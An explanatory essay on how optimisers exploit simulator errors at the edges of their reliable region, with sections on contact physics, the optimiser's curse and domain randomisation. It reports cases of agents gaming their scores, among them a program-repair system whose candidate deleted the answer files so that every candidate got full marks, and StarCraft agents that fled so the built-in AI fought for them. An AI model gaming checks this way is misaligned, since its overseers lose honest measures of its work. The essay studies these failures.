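# Why optimisers are drawn to the edges of a simulator, where it is least accurate

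## Simulators, policies and the gap between simulated and real results

A simulator is a computer program that stands in for a real system, such as a walking robot, a drone or a chemical plant, while engineers train or test something meant for that system. They usually train a policy, a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. An optimiser is any procedure that searches for the policy or design with the highest score. It runs inside the simulator, and engineers then move the winning policy to the real machine, a step called transfer. No simulator copies reality exactly, and roboticists call the whole difference between simulated and real behaviour, whatever its cause, the reality gap.

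### Why engineers train in simulation

A robot needs tens of millions of interactions to learn a stable two-legged gait by trial and error, which would take months of continuous running on hardware, according to *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (Bao, Peng and Zhou, 2025). The robot would fall over for much of that time, wear out its joints and need a person standing by to set it upright.

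A simulated robot can fall without breaking anything, and the simulator can run faster than real time in thousands of copies at once. The robotics company Figure said that it had gathered "years worth of simulated demonstrations in a few hours" for its walking robot. Lee (2026) recounts in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* that the resulting policy then worked unchanged on the physical robot. Engineers can also reset a simulation to exactly the same state. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, gives the example of a grasped object that starts to slip, which a simulator can repeat a thousand times from the same starting point while varying the friction.

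Training a policy in simulation requires a fast simulator. Training can take billions of calls to the simulator, according to *Contact Models in Robotics* (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, 2023), so making each call slightly faster saves a lot of time overall. Much of the inaccuracy in robot simulators comes from simplifications made for speed.

### How a policy learns from a simulated score

At each moment the simulated world has a state: the position and speed of every joint and object. The policy receives an observation of that state, perhaps only what the robot's sensors would register, and produces an action. The simulator computes the next state and a reward, a number that measures how well things are going. For a walking robot the reward might be forward speed minus a charge for energy. The return of a run adds up its rewards, usually with later ones counting for less:

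return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A policy's score is its average return over many runs.

Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error to raise this score. The training program runs the current policy, notes which actions led to higher returns than expected, makes those actions more likely, and repeats the process. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement for legged robots. The policy outputs target positions for the motors, a motor controller converts the targets into torques, and the simulator computes where the body goes next and what reward it earns. The policy is a neural network trained on thousands of hours of this experience, and it is small by current standards, typically under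 10 million parameters.

Other optimisers use the score differently. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of policies, discards the low scorers and makes randomly altered copies of the high scorers. Gradient ascent calculates which small change to a design would raise the score fastest. Unless engineers add real measurements, only the simulated score guides each search.

### Physics engines and world models

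A physics engine is a simulator whose authors wrote down the equations of motion. It advances them in small time steps. In the simplest scheme that Le Lidec and colleagues set out, a body moving freely obeys

M(v′ − v) = (τ − b)Δt,

where v and v′ are the velocities before and after the step, M describes how mass is distributed, τ is the torque from the motors, b collects gravity and the effects of rotation, and Δt is the length of the step. The engine solves for v′, moves the body accordingly and repeats. Free motion is close to a solved problem. A modern processor computes the free acceleration of a humanoid with 36 degrees of freedom in a few microseconds.

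Contact is much harder to simulate. When a foot lands, a force suddenly appears, and the engine has to find its size. Two laws constrain this force. The ground can push on the foot but never pull, and it pushes only while the two touch. Friction opposes sliding and cannot exceed a fixed multiple of the pushing force. These laws do not give the force as a function of the foot's position or speed, since a foot at rest on the floor is compatible with an upward push of any size, including zero. The engine must therefore solve for the forces at all contacts together. With friction included, the exact problem is nonconvex, and *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (2026) notes that no known algorithm is guaranteed to solve it at the velocity level in polynomial time. Convex approximations are easy to solve to any desired accuracy.

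So engines approximate, and they do it in different ways. *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021) compares three that roboticists use widely:

- Drake replaces the friction law with a smooth curve.
- MuJoCo solves a convex version of the contact problem, which is fast but can produce unphysical behaviour when objects slip.
- Bullet stops after a fixed number of iterations, whether or not the answer has settled.

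The time step is another compromise, because shorter steps are more accurate but take longer to compute. An engine comparison quoted in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) found that engines run beyond their largest stable time step "effectively simulate a different physics model", where a simulated hand can no longer hold its object. Le Lidec and colleagues tested several methods of simulating contact in the same code and concluded that some popular shortcuts "can severely widen the reality gap".

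A world model is a simulator learned from recorded data. Engineers train a neural network on many recorded examples to predict the state that follows a given state and action. Many recent world models predict video frames instead of positions and speeds. An optimiser can use a world model in place of a physics engine. Recordings can cover cloth, liquids and other things that are hard to write equations for. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) says that learning from real data could also make the reality gap smaller. But each prediction becomes the input to the next, so small errors compound over a long run. The errors are also harder to explain. An engineer can often trace a physics engine's mistake to a wrong parameter or a missing mechanism, as *Physical AI* observes, whereas a network's mistake is spread across its weights.

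Roboticists disagree about which approach will succeed. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder has "a high degree of confidence" in traditional simulators built from real-world data. Aljalbout and colleagues think the two may merge.

### Simulated score, real score and simulator error

Let x stand for whatever the optimiser chooses, a policy or a design. Its simulated score S(x) is what it earns in the simulator, and its real score R(x) is what the same x earns in reality. The simulator error is the difference:

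e(x) = S(x) − R(x).

The error is favourable when it is positive, meaning the simulator overrates x. Aljalbout and colleagues define a closely related quantity, the performance gap, as the absolute size of this difference. They distinguish it from the reality gap, which is the difference between the two environments and exists before anyone has trained a policy. Keeping the sign is useful for studying optimisers because a search for high S tends to select policies that the simulator overrates and avoid those it underrates.

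The error depends on x, and a great deal follows from that. For any two policies x and y,

S(x) − S(y) = [R(x) − R(y)] + [e(x) − e(y)].

If the simulator overrated every policy by the same two points, the last bracket would be zero and the optimiser would choose exactly as it would in reality. It can choose wrongly when the error differs between policies. Suppose a steady gait scores 8 in simulation and 7.5 on the real robot, while a bounding gait that gets an unrealistic push from a badly modelled floor scores 10 in simulation and 3 in reality. The errors are 0.5 and 7. The optimiser picks the bounding gait, which scores 4.5 points less than the steady gait on the real robot. A policy that gains simulated score through a simulator error exploits the simulator. The strict sense of the term also requires the simulator and reality to rank two policies in opposite orders, as they do here.

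Real simulators are also more accurate in some situations than in others. Walking simulates well because "the floor doesn't do anything," according to an explanation Lee passes on from Brian Machado, who runs the robotics company Bracket Bot. Hammering a nail is harder to simulate because it involves shifting forces and friction between hand and handle, and a slightly wrong model of these can reward a grip that fails on a real hammer. Accuracy can also depend on how hard a robot is working. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that simulators rarely model the battery, whose voltage sags under heavy load. The omission makes little difference when a robot walks slowly, but a robot that accelerates as hard as its motors allow will have less torque than it had in training.

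### How engineers establish where a simulator is reliable

The reliable region of a simulator consists of the states, actions and designs for which someone has shown that the simulator matches reality closely. Engineers establish this region mostly by measurement. In system identification, they record the real robot as it moves, feed the same commands to the simulator and search for the parameters that bring the simulated motion closest to the real one. These parameters include masses, friction, motor delays and the stiffness of the feet. Bao and colleagues formulate this as minimising the total mismatch between real and simulated outputs over all recorded runs and time steps, with a penalty for straying far from the initial guesses. For the two-legged robot Cassie, engineers had to run separate experiments to measure how its springy feet compress and rebound.

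Engineers can also replay recorded commands in the simulator and measure how far the simulated path drifts from the recorded one. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend this as a low-effort diagnostic when engineers cannot yet run a new policy on the robot.

Both procedures rely on data from states the real machine has already visited. Engineers sometimes design motions to expose the model's mistakes, but most recordings come from ordinary operation, because people usually avoid motions that might break an expensive robot. Formal measures can have the same bias. Aljalbout and colleagues, for example, define the gap in dynamics as the average disagreement between simulator and reality over states and actions drawn from the real system. This average can be small even if the simulator has large errors in states that the real system never visited.

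A simulator may still be right outside its reliable region, but no test has shown that it is. There is some reason to trust a physics engine at speeds nobody tested, because Newton's laws still hold there. There is less reason to trust a world model in a situation unlike any recorded one, since its training data doesn't determine what it should predict.

### The claim and its origin

The claim is that optimisation tends to move a policy or design out of the simulator's reliable region and towards its edges. An edge is a part of the simulator at or beyond the limit of that region, or at a limit of what the simulator allows, such as hard contacts, extreme speeds, states absent from its data, or places where parts of its software meet. Large errors tend to occur there. Some of them raise the score, and an optimiser selects these as readily as real improvements. The tendency should grow with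 optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly the search selects for the score, for example by trying more candidates. An early demonstration of the underlying mechanism comes from evolutionary robotics, which breeds robot controllers by artificial selection. In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey reported that a wrongly set simulator makes possible whole classes of behaviour that score well in simulation and "necessarily fail to work in reality".

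The roboticist Rodney Brooks had already warned of "a near certainty" that programs which worked well on simulated robots would fail completely on real ones. Jakobi and colleagues tested this with the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot under 6 centimetres across. They built a simulator from measurements of its motors and sensors, then evolved small neural networks to steer it around obstacles or towards a lamp. They ran the simulator with no random noise, with the noise they had measured on the real robot, and with double that amount. They did five evolutionary runs per task at each noise level.

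The obstacle task rewarded speed and balanced steering. One network evolved in a noise-free simulation scored by circling the room forever, which worked because the simulated robot could turn exactly ninety degrees every time. The real Khepera never did, so it drifted off its circuit and ran into things because the network was blind on one side.

Too much noise caused trouble as well. In a light-seeker evolved under double noise, two light sensors were only just lit when the robot faced the lamp, and their signals were too weak to drive it forward. In the simulator, noise regularly pushed both signals over the threshold. The noise on the real robot was too small to do this, so the robot jittered on the spot and sometimes backed into the wall. The researchers gave this network 7 out of 10 for its behaviour in simulation and 2 out of 10 for how well the real behaviour matched.

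With measured noise, the match averaged about 8 out of 10 on both tasks, against 5.4 to 6.8 at the other settings. The researchers assigned these marks subjectively over five runs each, so the averages deserve only modest weight. The two failures are better evidence, because in each the researchers could identify the feature of the simulator that the network relied on. Both failures concern the level of noise, so the wider claim about contacts, speeds and software needs separate evidence. Jakobi and colleagues concluded that a carefully built simulator could produce controllers that behaved almost identically in reality, at least for a robot this simple.

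Three decades later, that optimism looks largely justified for walking. *Physical AI* reports that walking policies trained entirely in simulation, with randomised physics and motor models learned from data, now routinely transfer to real robots without further training. Handling objects is harder, and transfer typically requires some real data. Aljalbout and colleagues call training in simulation a very successful paradigm, and say a simulator need not be exact if the policy can tolerate the differences. But they still list the old problem that a policy can do very well in simulation simply by "abusing modeling inaccuracies and simulator-specific corner cases".

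## Four kinds of edge in a simulator

Most of the well-known stories of optimisers exploiting simulators come from two collections. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, gathered theirs from researchers who evolve programs, robots and virtual creatures. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, did the same for machine learning more widely. Neither team sorted its cases by the part of the simulator involved. Sorted that way, the cases suggest four kinds of edge:

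- The permitted space has limits, such as how far an agent may travel, how low a robot may sink before the run ends, or how large a part may be. Designers set these limits, or forget to.
- The data or tests behind a simulator have limits, and beyond them nobody has checked its predictions. For instance, a policy trained inside a learned model of the video game Doom found ways of moving that made the monsters' fireballs vanish.
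- The numerical method breaks down under some conditions, typically hard contact, overlapping bodies, fast motion or numbers too large for the computer to store. There the program no longer follows its own equations.
- Seams join the simulated world to the software around it. This software turns an agent's choices into forces, resets a run, takes over when no agent is in charge, and adds up the score.

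### Limits of the permitted space

The most famous case comes from the AI company OpenAI. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a world built on the MuJoCo physics engine. Each team had one to three players, and the world contained boxes, ramps and walls. An agent could push itself along, grab an object or lock it in place. At each step the hiders earned 1 point if no seeker could see any of them and lost 1 otherwise, and the seekers earned the opposite. To give the hiders a head start, the seekers could not move and nobody scored for the first 40 per cent of a game.

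In early versions the floor was endless, and some hiders learned to grab an object and run away behind it. The seekers never caught up. According to Dharna and colleagues, the team put walls around the playing area and changed the reward. In the published version, an agent loses 10 points if it strays too far outside an 18-metre square, ten times what a hider can earn in a step.

The physics was working properly here, and children could play the same trick in an open field. The designers had imagined a game in an enclosed yard, but their program did not include the enclosure.

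In another case, researchers removed a limit on purpose. A simulated humanoid in a standard robotics test has to move forward as fast as possible, and the run ends if its torso drops below a set height. Ending the run there saves computing time. It also helps learning, because a robot that walks well for ten seconds and then thrashes on the floor would otherwise lose credit for its good steps. Batra and colleagues told Dharna and colleagues that they had removed the height limit. The humanoid fell over at once and learned to push itself along with its hips, keeping its torso and hands in the air. Its feet hardly ever touched the ground. Whether a real humanoid could do this would depend on how the floor grips its hips, which few people have had reason to model carefully.

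The case is weaker evidence of a drift towards edges than it looks. Batra and colleagues used an algorithm designed to look for a good gait at every possible share of foot contact, from always to never, so it was bound to search the corner with no foot contact. Lehman and colleagues describe a similar search with a simulated six-legged robot. Its designers thought walking with no foot on the ground was impossible, but the search found a gait in which the robot lay on its back and walked on its elbows.

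### Where the numerical method breaks down

In 1994 Karl Sims published a system that bred virtual creatures inside a physics simulation. Their bodies were connected blocks and their brains were small networks that twisted the joints, and evolution shaped both at once. According to Lehman and colleagues, some of the creatures bred for swimming moved at impossible speeds by quickly twitching small body parts.

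They could do this because Sims's simulator at first used Euler's method, the simplest way of advancing motion through time:

x′ = x + vΔt

v′ = v + aΔt

Here x, v and a are a part's position, velocity and acceleration at the start of a step of length Δt, and x′ and v′ are the values at the end. The method assumes that velocity and acceleration stay constant during the step, which is nearly true of slow motion and badly wrong for fast motion. A part on a spring makes the error easy to calculate. If it swings with angular frequency ω, so that a = −ω²x, its true energy never changes, but each Euler step multiplies the energy by

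1 + (ωΔt)².

With steps of a millisecond, a part that swings once a second gains about 4 per cent in energy every second, while the energy of one that swings ten times a second grows about fiftyfold. These figures show why twitching fast would be an advantage, though they do not describe Sims's creatures, which had muscles and swam against drag. Using the new velocity v′ in the first equation, as many modern engines do, stops this steady growth.

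The creatures that Sims bred for jumping exploited a different fault, this one in the collision code. If a creature knocked the corners of two of its own body parts together in a certain way, the code wrongly threw it into the air. After Sims fixed both faults, the creatures evolved ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

Cheney and colleagues later met a related problem with soft robots made of many small cells. To save computing time, their simulator adjusted its time step automatically, taking longer steps for creatures with fewer cells on the assumption that they would be more stable. Evolution shrank the creatures to a handful of cells. During the long steps, a creature's lowest cells sank into the ground before the program detected the collision. The engine then pushed them out with a strong upward force, and this free energy let the creatures vibrate across the floor. The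 researchers raised the minimum size, increased the damping at ground contact and changed the formula for the time step.

The hide-and-seek agents also found errors in how the simulator handled contact. After seekers learned to use ramps to climb into the hiders' shelters, some hiders responded by pushing a ramp into a corner of the playing area at the right angle, and it went through the wall and out of the game. Dharna and colleagues do not explain how, but a likely mechanism is the same overlap that helped the soft robots. Engines often let bodies overlap slightly and then push them apart, and if an object gets far enough into a wall, the shortest way out may be on the far side. Packt Hub, a technology news site, repeated OpenAI's description of seekers that ran at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and launched themselves upwards.

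A simulator can fail even when its equations give the right force, because the program can only store numbers up to a certain size. In 1997 Feldt evolved controllers for the cable brakes that stop aircraft as they land on a carrier, and scored them partly on how little stress they put on the aircraft. Lehman and colleagues report that near-perfect solutions appeared almost immediately. These controllers braked so hard that the value for the force exceeded the largest number the program could store and rolled over to zero, which the scoring code treated as no stress on the aircraft.

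### Seams between the simulation and its software

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) presents a benchmark built on the war game StarCraft II. Each unit in one army is controlled by its own learning agent, which sees only the unit's surroundings, and the game's scripted AI commands the other army. Jakob Foerster, a member of the team, told Dharna and colleagues that in the first experiments the rewards rose and training seemed to be going well. The team then found that the agents had learned to run out of the simulator's "field of control", where the game's built-in AI, which Foerster calls "pretty competent", took over the units and fought the battle for them.

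The army did win, but the win rate greatly overstated what the agents had learned, because the same policy would just run away in a battle without the fallback. The team changed the boundary so that the built-in AI could no longer step in. The published benchmark also removes other help from the game. An idle unit in StarCraft II normally fires back when attacked, but Samvelyan and colleagues switched this off for the learning side so that the agents would have to work out their own tactics.

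Box surfing, the best-known trick of the hide-and-seek agents, also seems to belong at a seam. The agents found it late. After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to get in, and 10 million games later the hiders were dragging the ramps away and locking them. Baker and colleagues expected this to be the last development, but after 380 million games in total, seekers began to carry a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the hiders' shelter.

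A real person standing on a box cannot drive it along like this, because to move forward they have to push backwards on the box, and the two forces cancel. In the simulation, the command to move added a force to the agent with no reaction on anything else. This works well enough as a substitute for walking on the floor, because the floor would supply the push. But the force did not depend on touching the floor, so it still worked on top of a box, and an agent that gripped the box took it along. Dharna and colleagues call this a bug in the physics simulator, but the fault seems to lie in the code that turned commands into forces, since MuJoCo correctly calculated what such a force would do.

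The scoring code can also be an edge that an optimiser exploits. Lehman and colleagues describe GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolution. In one experiment, it compared each candidate program's output with correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files. With nothing left to compare, the scoring code gave every candidate full marks.

### Extreme and badly modelled are different things

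An optimiser can go to an extreme without meeting any simulator error. Gagné and colleagues used evolution to design a system of lenses that outperformed two earlier families of designs by a factor of two. According to Lehman and colleagues, it met every formal requirement of the problem, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. The requirements didn't limit the lenses to a practical size. The simulated score was probably about right, apart perhaps from the light that so much glass would absorb, because light bends by the same laws in thick and thin lenses.

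Large errors can also occur in ordinary conditions. The soft robots got their free energy from resting on the ground, a very ordinary kind of contact. A rule about time steps made their simulator least accurate for the simplest bodies. The light-seeking Khepera robot that Jakobi and colleagues evolved under too much noise relied on an error while it sat still and faced a lamp.

A result can also be both extreme and badly modelled, such as a braking force too large for the computer to store. William Punch got another such result when he worked with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search put all the atoms at the same point in space, where the physicists' energy formula gave an excellent score but no longer had any physical meaning. After the physicists corrected the formula, the search found another arrangement that broke a different physical law, and they ended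 the collaboration.

The difference affects which fixes work. A cap on size would have ruled out the giant lens, but simulating the optics more accurately would have left it just as thick. The cap would not have ruled out the soft robots. Preventing those would have taken a minimum size and better simulation of contact.

### Exploiting the simulator and gaming the objective

Specification gaming means meeting the stated objective in a way its designer did not intend. It does not require a simulator error. Sims scored his creatures on their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. They evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over, and some added a somersault to travel further. A real tower would fall just as fast. Sims stopped this by letting each creature settle before the scoring began.

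In another example, the designers of the StarCraft agents rewarded them for damaging enemy units, including the units' shields. The Protoss, one of the game's species, have shields that grow back, as the game's makers intended. Mikayel Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the agents learned to spare these enemies, let the shields recover and shoot at them again.

Dharna and colleagues use "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" as two names for the same thing, which they divide into two kinds. In the first, the reward is at fault and the designers have to change it. In the second, the reward is reasonable but the environment has a glitch or lacks a constraint, so the designers have to repair the environment. Dharna and colleagues call the boundary between the two "necessarily fuzzy". To stop the runaway hiders, for example, the researchers built walls, which changed the environment,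 and added a penalty, which changed the reward, and either repair seems sensible. Dharna and colleagues also note that the case of the StarCraft units that left the field of control would have counted as a flaw in the reward if the team had penalised the agents for leaving. It seems odd that a behaviour's category should depend on how somebody later fixes it.

Another test is whether the same behaviour would still score well in the real system. Running away behind a box and toppling over would still work, but twitching through water and surfing on a box would not, so those two exploit the simulator. The test is less clear for hide-and-seek than for a robot because the game did not simulate any particular real one, so we can only go by how boxes and people generally behave. The test is still useful for predicting what more accurate physics would have prevented, which is the twitching swimmers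 but not the falling towers.

An optimiser can also exploit a simulator without visible gaming. The simulated Khepera that circled its room avoided obstacles in a way its designers might have accepted. The behaviour failed on the real robot only because it depended on turning exactly ninety degrees.

### A circuit that became a radio

Something similar can happen without a simulator. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave, at a frequency of 25,000 cycles per second. Engineers usually set an oscillator's frequency with a capacitor, but Layzell left capacitors out. A computer connected ten real transistors through a grid of electronic switches, measured what each circuit did and bred new circuits from the best. Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so Layzell also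 rewarded any strong output, even noise, to give the search somewhere to start.

Ten of the twenty runs produced true oscillators within 1 per cent of the target frequency. But some circuits scored highly without oscillating steadily. They used the metal tracks of the circuit board as an aerial and amplified radio signals from nearby computers. These signals were stable enough over the two-millisecond measurement to earn a good score.

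Some of the true oscillators also depended on their surroundings. A few stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In earlier experiments, circuits had worked only while Layzell's oscilloscope was connected, because they were using it as a path to earth.

Layzell measured every score on the real circuit, so there was no simulator error in the sense of S − R. The radio can count as specification gaming, since the score rewarded amplified noise. That doesn't cover the oscillators that needed the soldering iron, which did what Layzell wanted as long as the bench setup stayed the same. Both cases can also be described as a gap between test and use, because the laboratory stood in for all the other places where someone might use the circuit, and the score there was higher than it would be elsewhere. On this view, exploitation needs only a test that differs from the conditions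 of use, and a simulator is one such test.

The radio also fits poorly with the idea that optimisers are drawn to extremes. Signals from a desktop computer are ordinary in a laboratory, and the circuits used them because they were available and raised the score.

Bird and Layzell argue that a search in simulation could not have built this radio. A programmer has to decide which parts of the surroundings can affect a circuit, and nobody would have thought to include the computers on the next desk. When they simulated the true oscillators, with all the stray capacitance they expected to find in the hardware, the circuits did not oscillate. So an optimiser in a simulator can exploit only what its programmers put in, including their mistakes, while one tested on physical hardware can also exploit many influences that nobody has listed.

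### How often optimisers do this

Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes as a "greatest hits" collection. Dharna and colleagues present 26, of which 16 are new first-hand accounts. The stories come from the work of well over a hundred researchers and involve evolution, reinforcement learning, physics engines and commercial games. This range is enough to establish that the behaviour is not peculiar to one engine or algorithm.

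The two collections can't give a rate of exploitation, because nobody counted the training runs in which nothing odd happened. They include only stories that surprised somebody, which leaves out uneventful runs and makes exploitation look more common than it is. They probably also leave out many exploits that looked like ordinary good behaviour, which makes it look less common. Dharna and colleagues write that creativity and mischief are "the rule and not the exception" for AI agents, but a collection of surprising cases cannot support that claim. OpenAI wrote of its hide-and-seek project that agents find unintended exploits "quite often". That is the impression of people who saw many runs, but OpenAI gave no figure for it.

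The story of the runaway hiders can be retold without mentioning how often they appeared. Dharna and colleagues write that the hiders "would always win". In captions repeated by Packt Hub, OpenAI said that hiders learned to run away endlessly only "in rare cases". Both may be true, if few hiders learned the trick and those that did always won.

The anecdotes are also poor evidence that exploits gather at edges. The four kinds of edge are so broad that someone sorting the cases afterwards can fit almost any exploit into one of them. A proper test would measure a simulator's errors across many states before training, then record which states the optimiser's policies visit.

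## Why picking the best simulated score picks simulator error

An optimiser need not be ingenious to end up with a policy that its simulator overrates. It only has to pick the highest of many imperfect scores. The statistical argument for this has three premises:

- The search has access to the simulated score, S = R + e, but not to the real score R or the simulator error e separately.
- Errors are more spread out at the simulator's edges than in its reliable region, so large errors of either sign are more common there.
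- The search reaches the edges.

If these conditions hold, candidates from the edges make up a larger share of the top scorers than of all candidates, and those top scorers tend to score worse in reality than in the simulator.

### The optimiser's curse

The policy with the best simulated score tends to be somewhat disappointing in reality, even if the simulator is equally accurate for every policy. Suppose three policies all have a real score of 0, and the simulator's errors are independent and average zero, with a standard deviation (a measure of their typical size) of 1. Each simulated score is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so an engineer who picks that policy should expect its score to drop by 0.85 on the real robot. This effect is called the optimiser's curse, a name that seems to come from a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler, according to *The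 optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University.

The curse gets worse with more options. Muehlhauser (2011), in *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, quotes a textbook calculation in which the expected disappointment is about two standard deviations for 30 options and about 3.2 for 1,000.

Economists know a similar effect from auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it and then regrets the price. They call this the winner's curse, and many authors now use the two names interchangeably. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) traces the auction version to 1971.

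The optimiser's curse is weaker when the options differ by a lot. Smith and Winkler calculated its size for three options whose real values were equal steps apart. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the figures, because a fault in their program had made the curse look milder than it is. With steps of one error standard deviation, the expected disappointment is 0.54 (originally printed as 0.22), and the best option is chosen 73 per cent of the time. With steps of three standard deviations, the disappointment falls to 0.07 and the best option is chosen 98 per cent of the time. A rough simulator may therefore be able to tell a robot that walks from one that falls over, but still be a poor guide to which of the ten best gaits is the best.

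### How much of a high score is real

Suppose that R and e are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, and that their standard deviations are σR and σe. A policy has a simulated score of s. If its real score is r, its error must be s − r, so the probability of each possible r is proportional to

exp(−r²/2σR²) × exp(−(s − r)²/2σe²).

The first factor measures how common a real score of r is, and the second how common the error is that would turn r into s. Their product is another normal curve in r, so its mean lies at its peak. Setting the derivative of the exponent to zero gives r/σR² = (s − r)/σe², and solving for r gives

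E[R | S = s] = s·σR²/(σR² + σe²).

The left-hand side is the average real score of all policies whose simulated score is s. On average, half of a high simulated score is real if real scores and errors have the same spread, and a tenth is real if errors are spread three times as widely.

Smith and Winkler propose ranking the options by corrected values like this one instead of the raw estimates. If every option has the same error spread, the correction shrinks all the scores equally and leaves the ranking unchanged, but it can change the ranking when the spreads differ. A reader of Muehlhauser's essay illustrated the second case with ten boxes of gold coins. One box was labelled with its exact count, 50. The other nine each held 45 coins, but the reader had altered the number on each by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die. The highest of these numbers was 60, so anyone who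 took that box got five fewer coins than the accurately labelled box held.

The correction requires some idea of how real scores and errors are distributed. Another reader objected that it isn't obvious where this prior knowledge would come from. The objection is especially strong for simulators, because engineers have measured errors mostly in the reliable region and know least about σe at the edges. An ordinary optimiser makes no correction and ranks policies by S.

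### A thousand candidates, a hundred of them at the edge

Suppose that, of 1,000 candidate policies, 900 lie in the simulator's interior, where its scoring errors have a standard deviation of 1, and 100 lie at its edge, where the standard deviation is 3. Real scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in both groups, so edge policies are no better or worse on average in reality.

Simulated scores then have a standard deviation of √(1 + 1) ≈ 1.41 in the interior and √(1 + 9) ≈ 3.16 at the edge. For each simulated score, the table gives the expected number of candidates above it and the average real score of candidates with exactly that simulated score.

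| Simulated score s | Interior candidates above s | Edge candidates above s | Edge share above s | Average real score at s, interior | Average real score at s, edge | Average real score at s, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71 | 26 | 27% | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 15 | 17 | 53% | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 10 | 83% | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 5.7 | 97% | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 2.9 | over 99% | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

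Only a tenth of the candidates are at the edge, but they make up about 53 per cent of those with simulated scores above 3 and 97 per cent of those above 5. A candidate with a simulated score of exactly 5 has an expected real score of 2.5 if it is in the interior and 0.5 if it is at the edge.

The last column is the most worrying because the average real score in the mixed population peaks at a simulated score of about 3.5 and then falls. Within each group a higher simulated score always predicts a higher real one, but the candidates at higher simulated scores come increasingly from the edge. An engineer who searched only the interior would expect a winner with a simulated score of about 4.5 and a real score of about 2.3. Adding the hundred edge candidates raises the winner's expected simulated score to about 7.9 and lowers its expected real score to about 0.8.

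Searching harder makes the edge's share larger. At any given score s, the ratio of edge to interior candidates is

0.05 × exp(0.2s²),

which grows without limit as s rises. If the engineer tries only ten candidates, nine interior and one at the edge, the winner comes from the edge about a quarter of the time. With a hundred candidates in the same proportion it does so about three-quarters of the time, and with a thousand more than 99 per cent of the time.

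These numbers are invented, and the size of the effect depends on them. If the error spread at the edge is 1.5 instead of 3, the share of policies scoring above 5 that come from the edge drops from 97 to about 60 per cent. The example also assumes that edge policies are no better in reality than other policies, but good designs often sit near a physical limit.

There is reason to expect a simulator fitted to data to have larger errors at the edges, because fitting usually minimises the average squared error over the recorded situations. An error of 10 in one per cent of those situations adds the same to the average as an error of 1 in all of them, and an error in a situation nobody recorded adds nothing. Bastani and colleagues construct two examples in which a model looks highly accurate overall but has large errors in a small or rarely sampled part of the input space.

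### Training on many random simulators

Domain randomisation trains a policy across many copies of a simulator, with parameters such as friction and mass drawn at random for each copy. Selection produces a similar bias here. In *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019) call it the Simulation Optimization Bias.

Let ξ be one draw of the parameters, which they call a domain, and let J(θ, ξ) be the expected return in that domain of a policy with parameters θ. The true target is J(θ), the average of J(θ, ξ) over all possible domains. Training can use only n sampled domains, so it maximises the sample average

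Ĵₙ(θ) = (1/n)[J(θ, ξ₁) + … + J(θ, ξₙ)].

The bias is the expected score of the best policy on the sample, minus the best score that any policy can achieve on the true average:

bias = E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] − max J(θ).

It can never be negative. To see why, let θ* be the policy that is best on the true average. On any particular sample, the highest score is at least the score of θ*, since θ* is one of the candidates. Averaging over samples gives

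E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] ≥ E[Ĵₙ(θ*)] = J(θ*) = max J(θ).

This follows from Jensen's inequality, because the maximum is a convex function and the average of a convex function is at least its value at the average input.

Suppose half of all floors are slippery and half are rough. One gait scores 10 on slippery floors and 0 on rough ones, a second does the reverse, and a third scores 6 on both. The third has the best true average, 6 against 5 for each of the others. With one sampled floor, one of the first two gaits always scores 10, so the bias is 10 − 6 = 4. With two floors, half of all samples contain one of each type, and the third gait wins with 6. In the other half, both floors are the same type, and one of the first two gaits wins with 10. The expected top score is therefore 8, and the bias is 2. The bias falls to 1.5 with three floors and 1.25 with four.

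Muratore and colleagues prove that adding a training domain never increases the expected bias. Leaving out each domain in turn splits a sample of n + 1 domains into n + 1 smaller samples of n domains, and a policy's score on the full sample is the average of its scores on these. An optimiser that could choose a separate policy for each smaller sample would do at least as well as one that had to use the same policy for all of them. The expected top score on each smaller sample is the expected top score for n domains, so the expected top score for n + 1 domains cannot be higher, and so neither can the bias. For example, a policy can exploit the quirks of one floor more easily than the quirks of a hundred floors at once.

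The engineer's disappointment is larger than the bias if the chosen policy is not the best one. With one sampled floor, the specialist scores 10 in training and 5 on the true average. The bias accounts for 4 of the 5 points lost, and choosing the wrong gait accounts for the other 1. Muratore and colleagues' SPOTA algorithm estimates this kind of shortfall from samples and uses the estimate to decide when to stop training.

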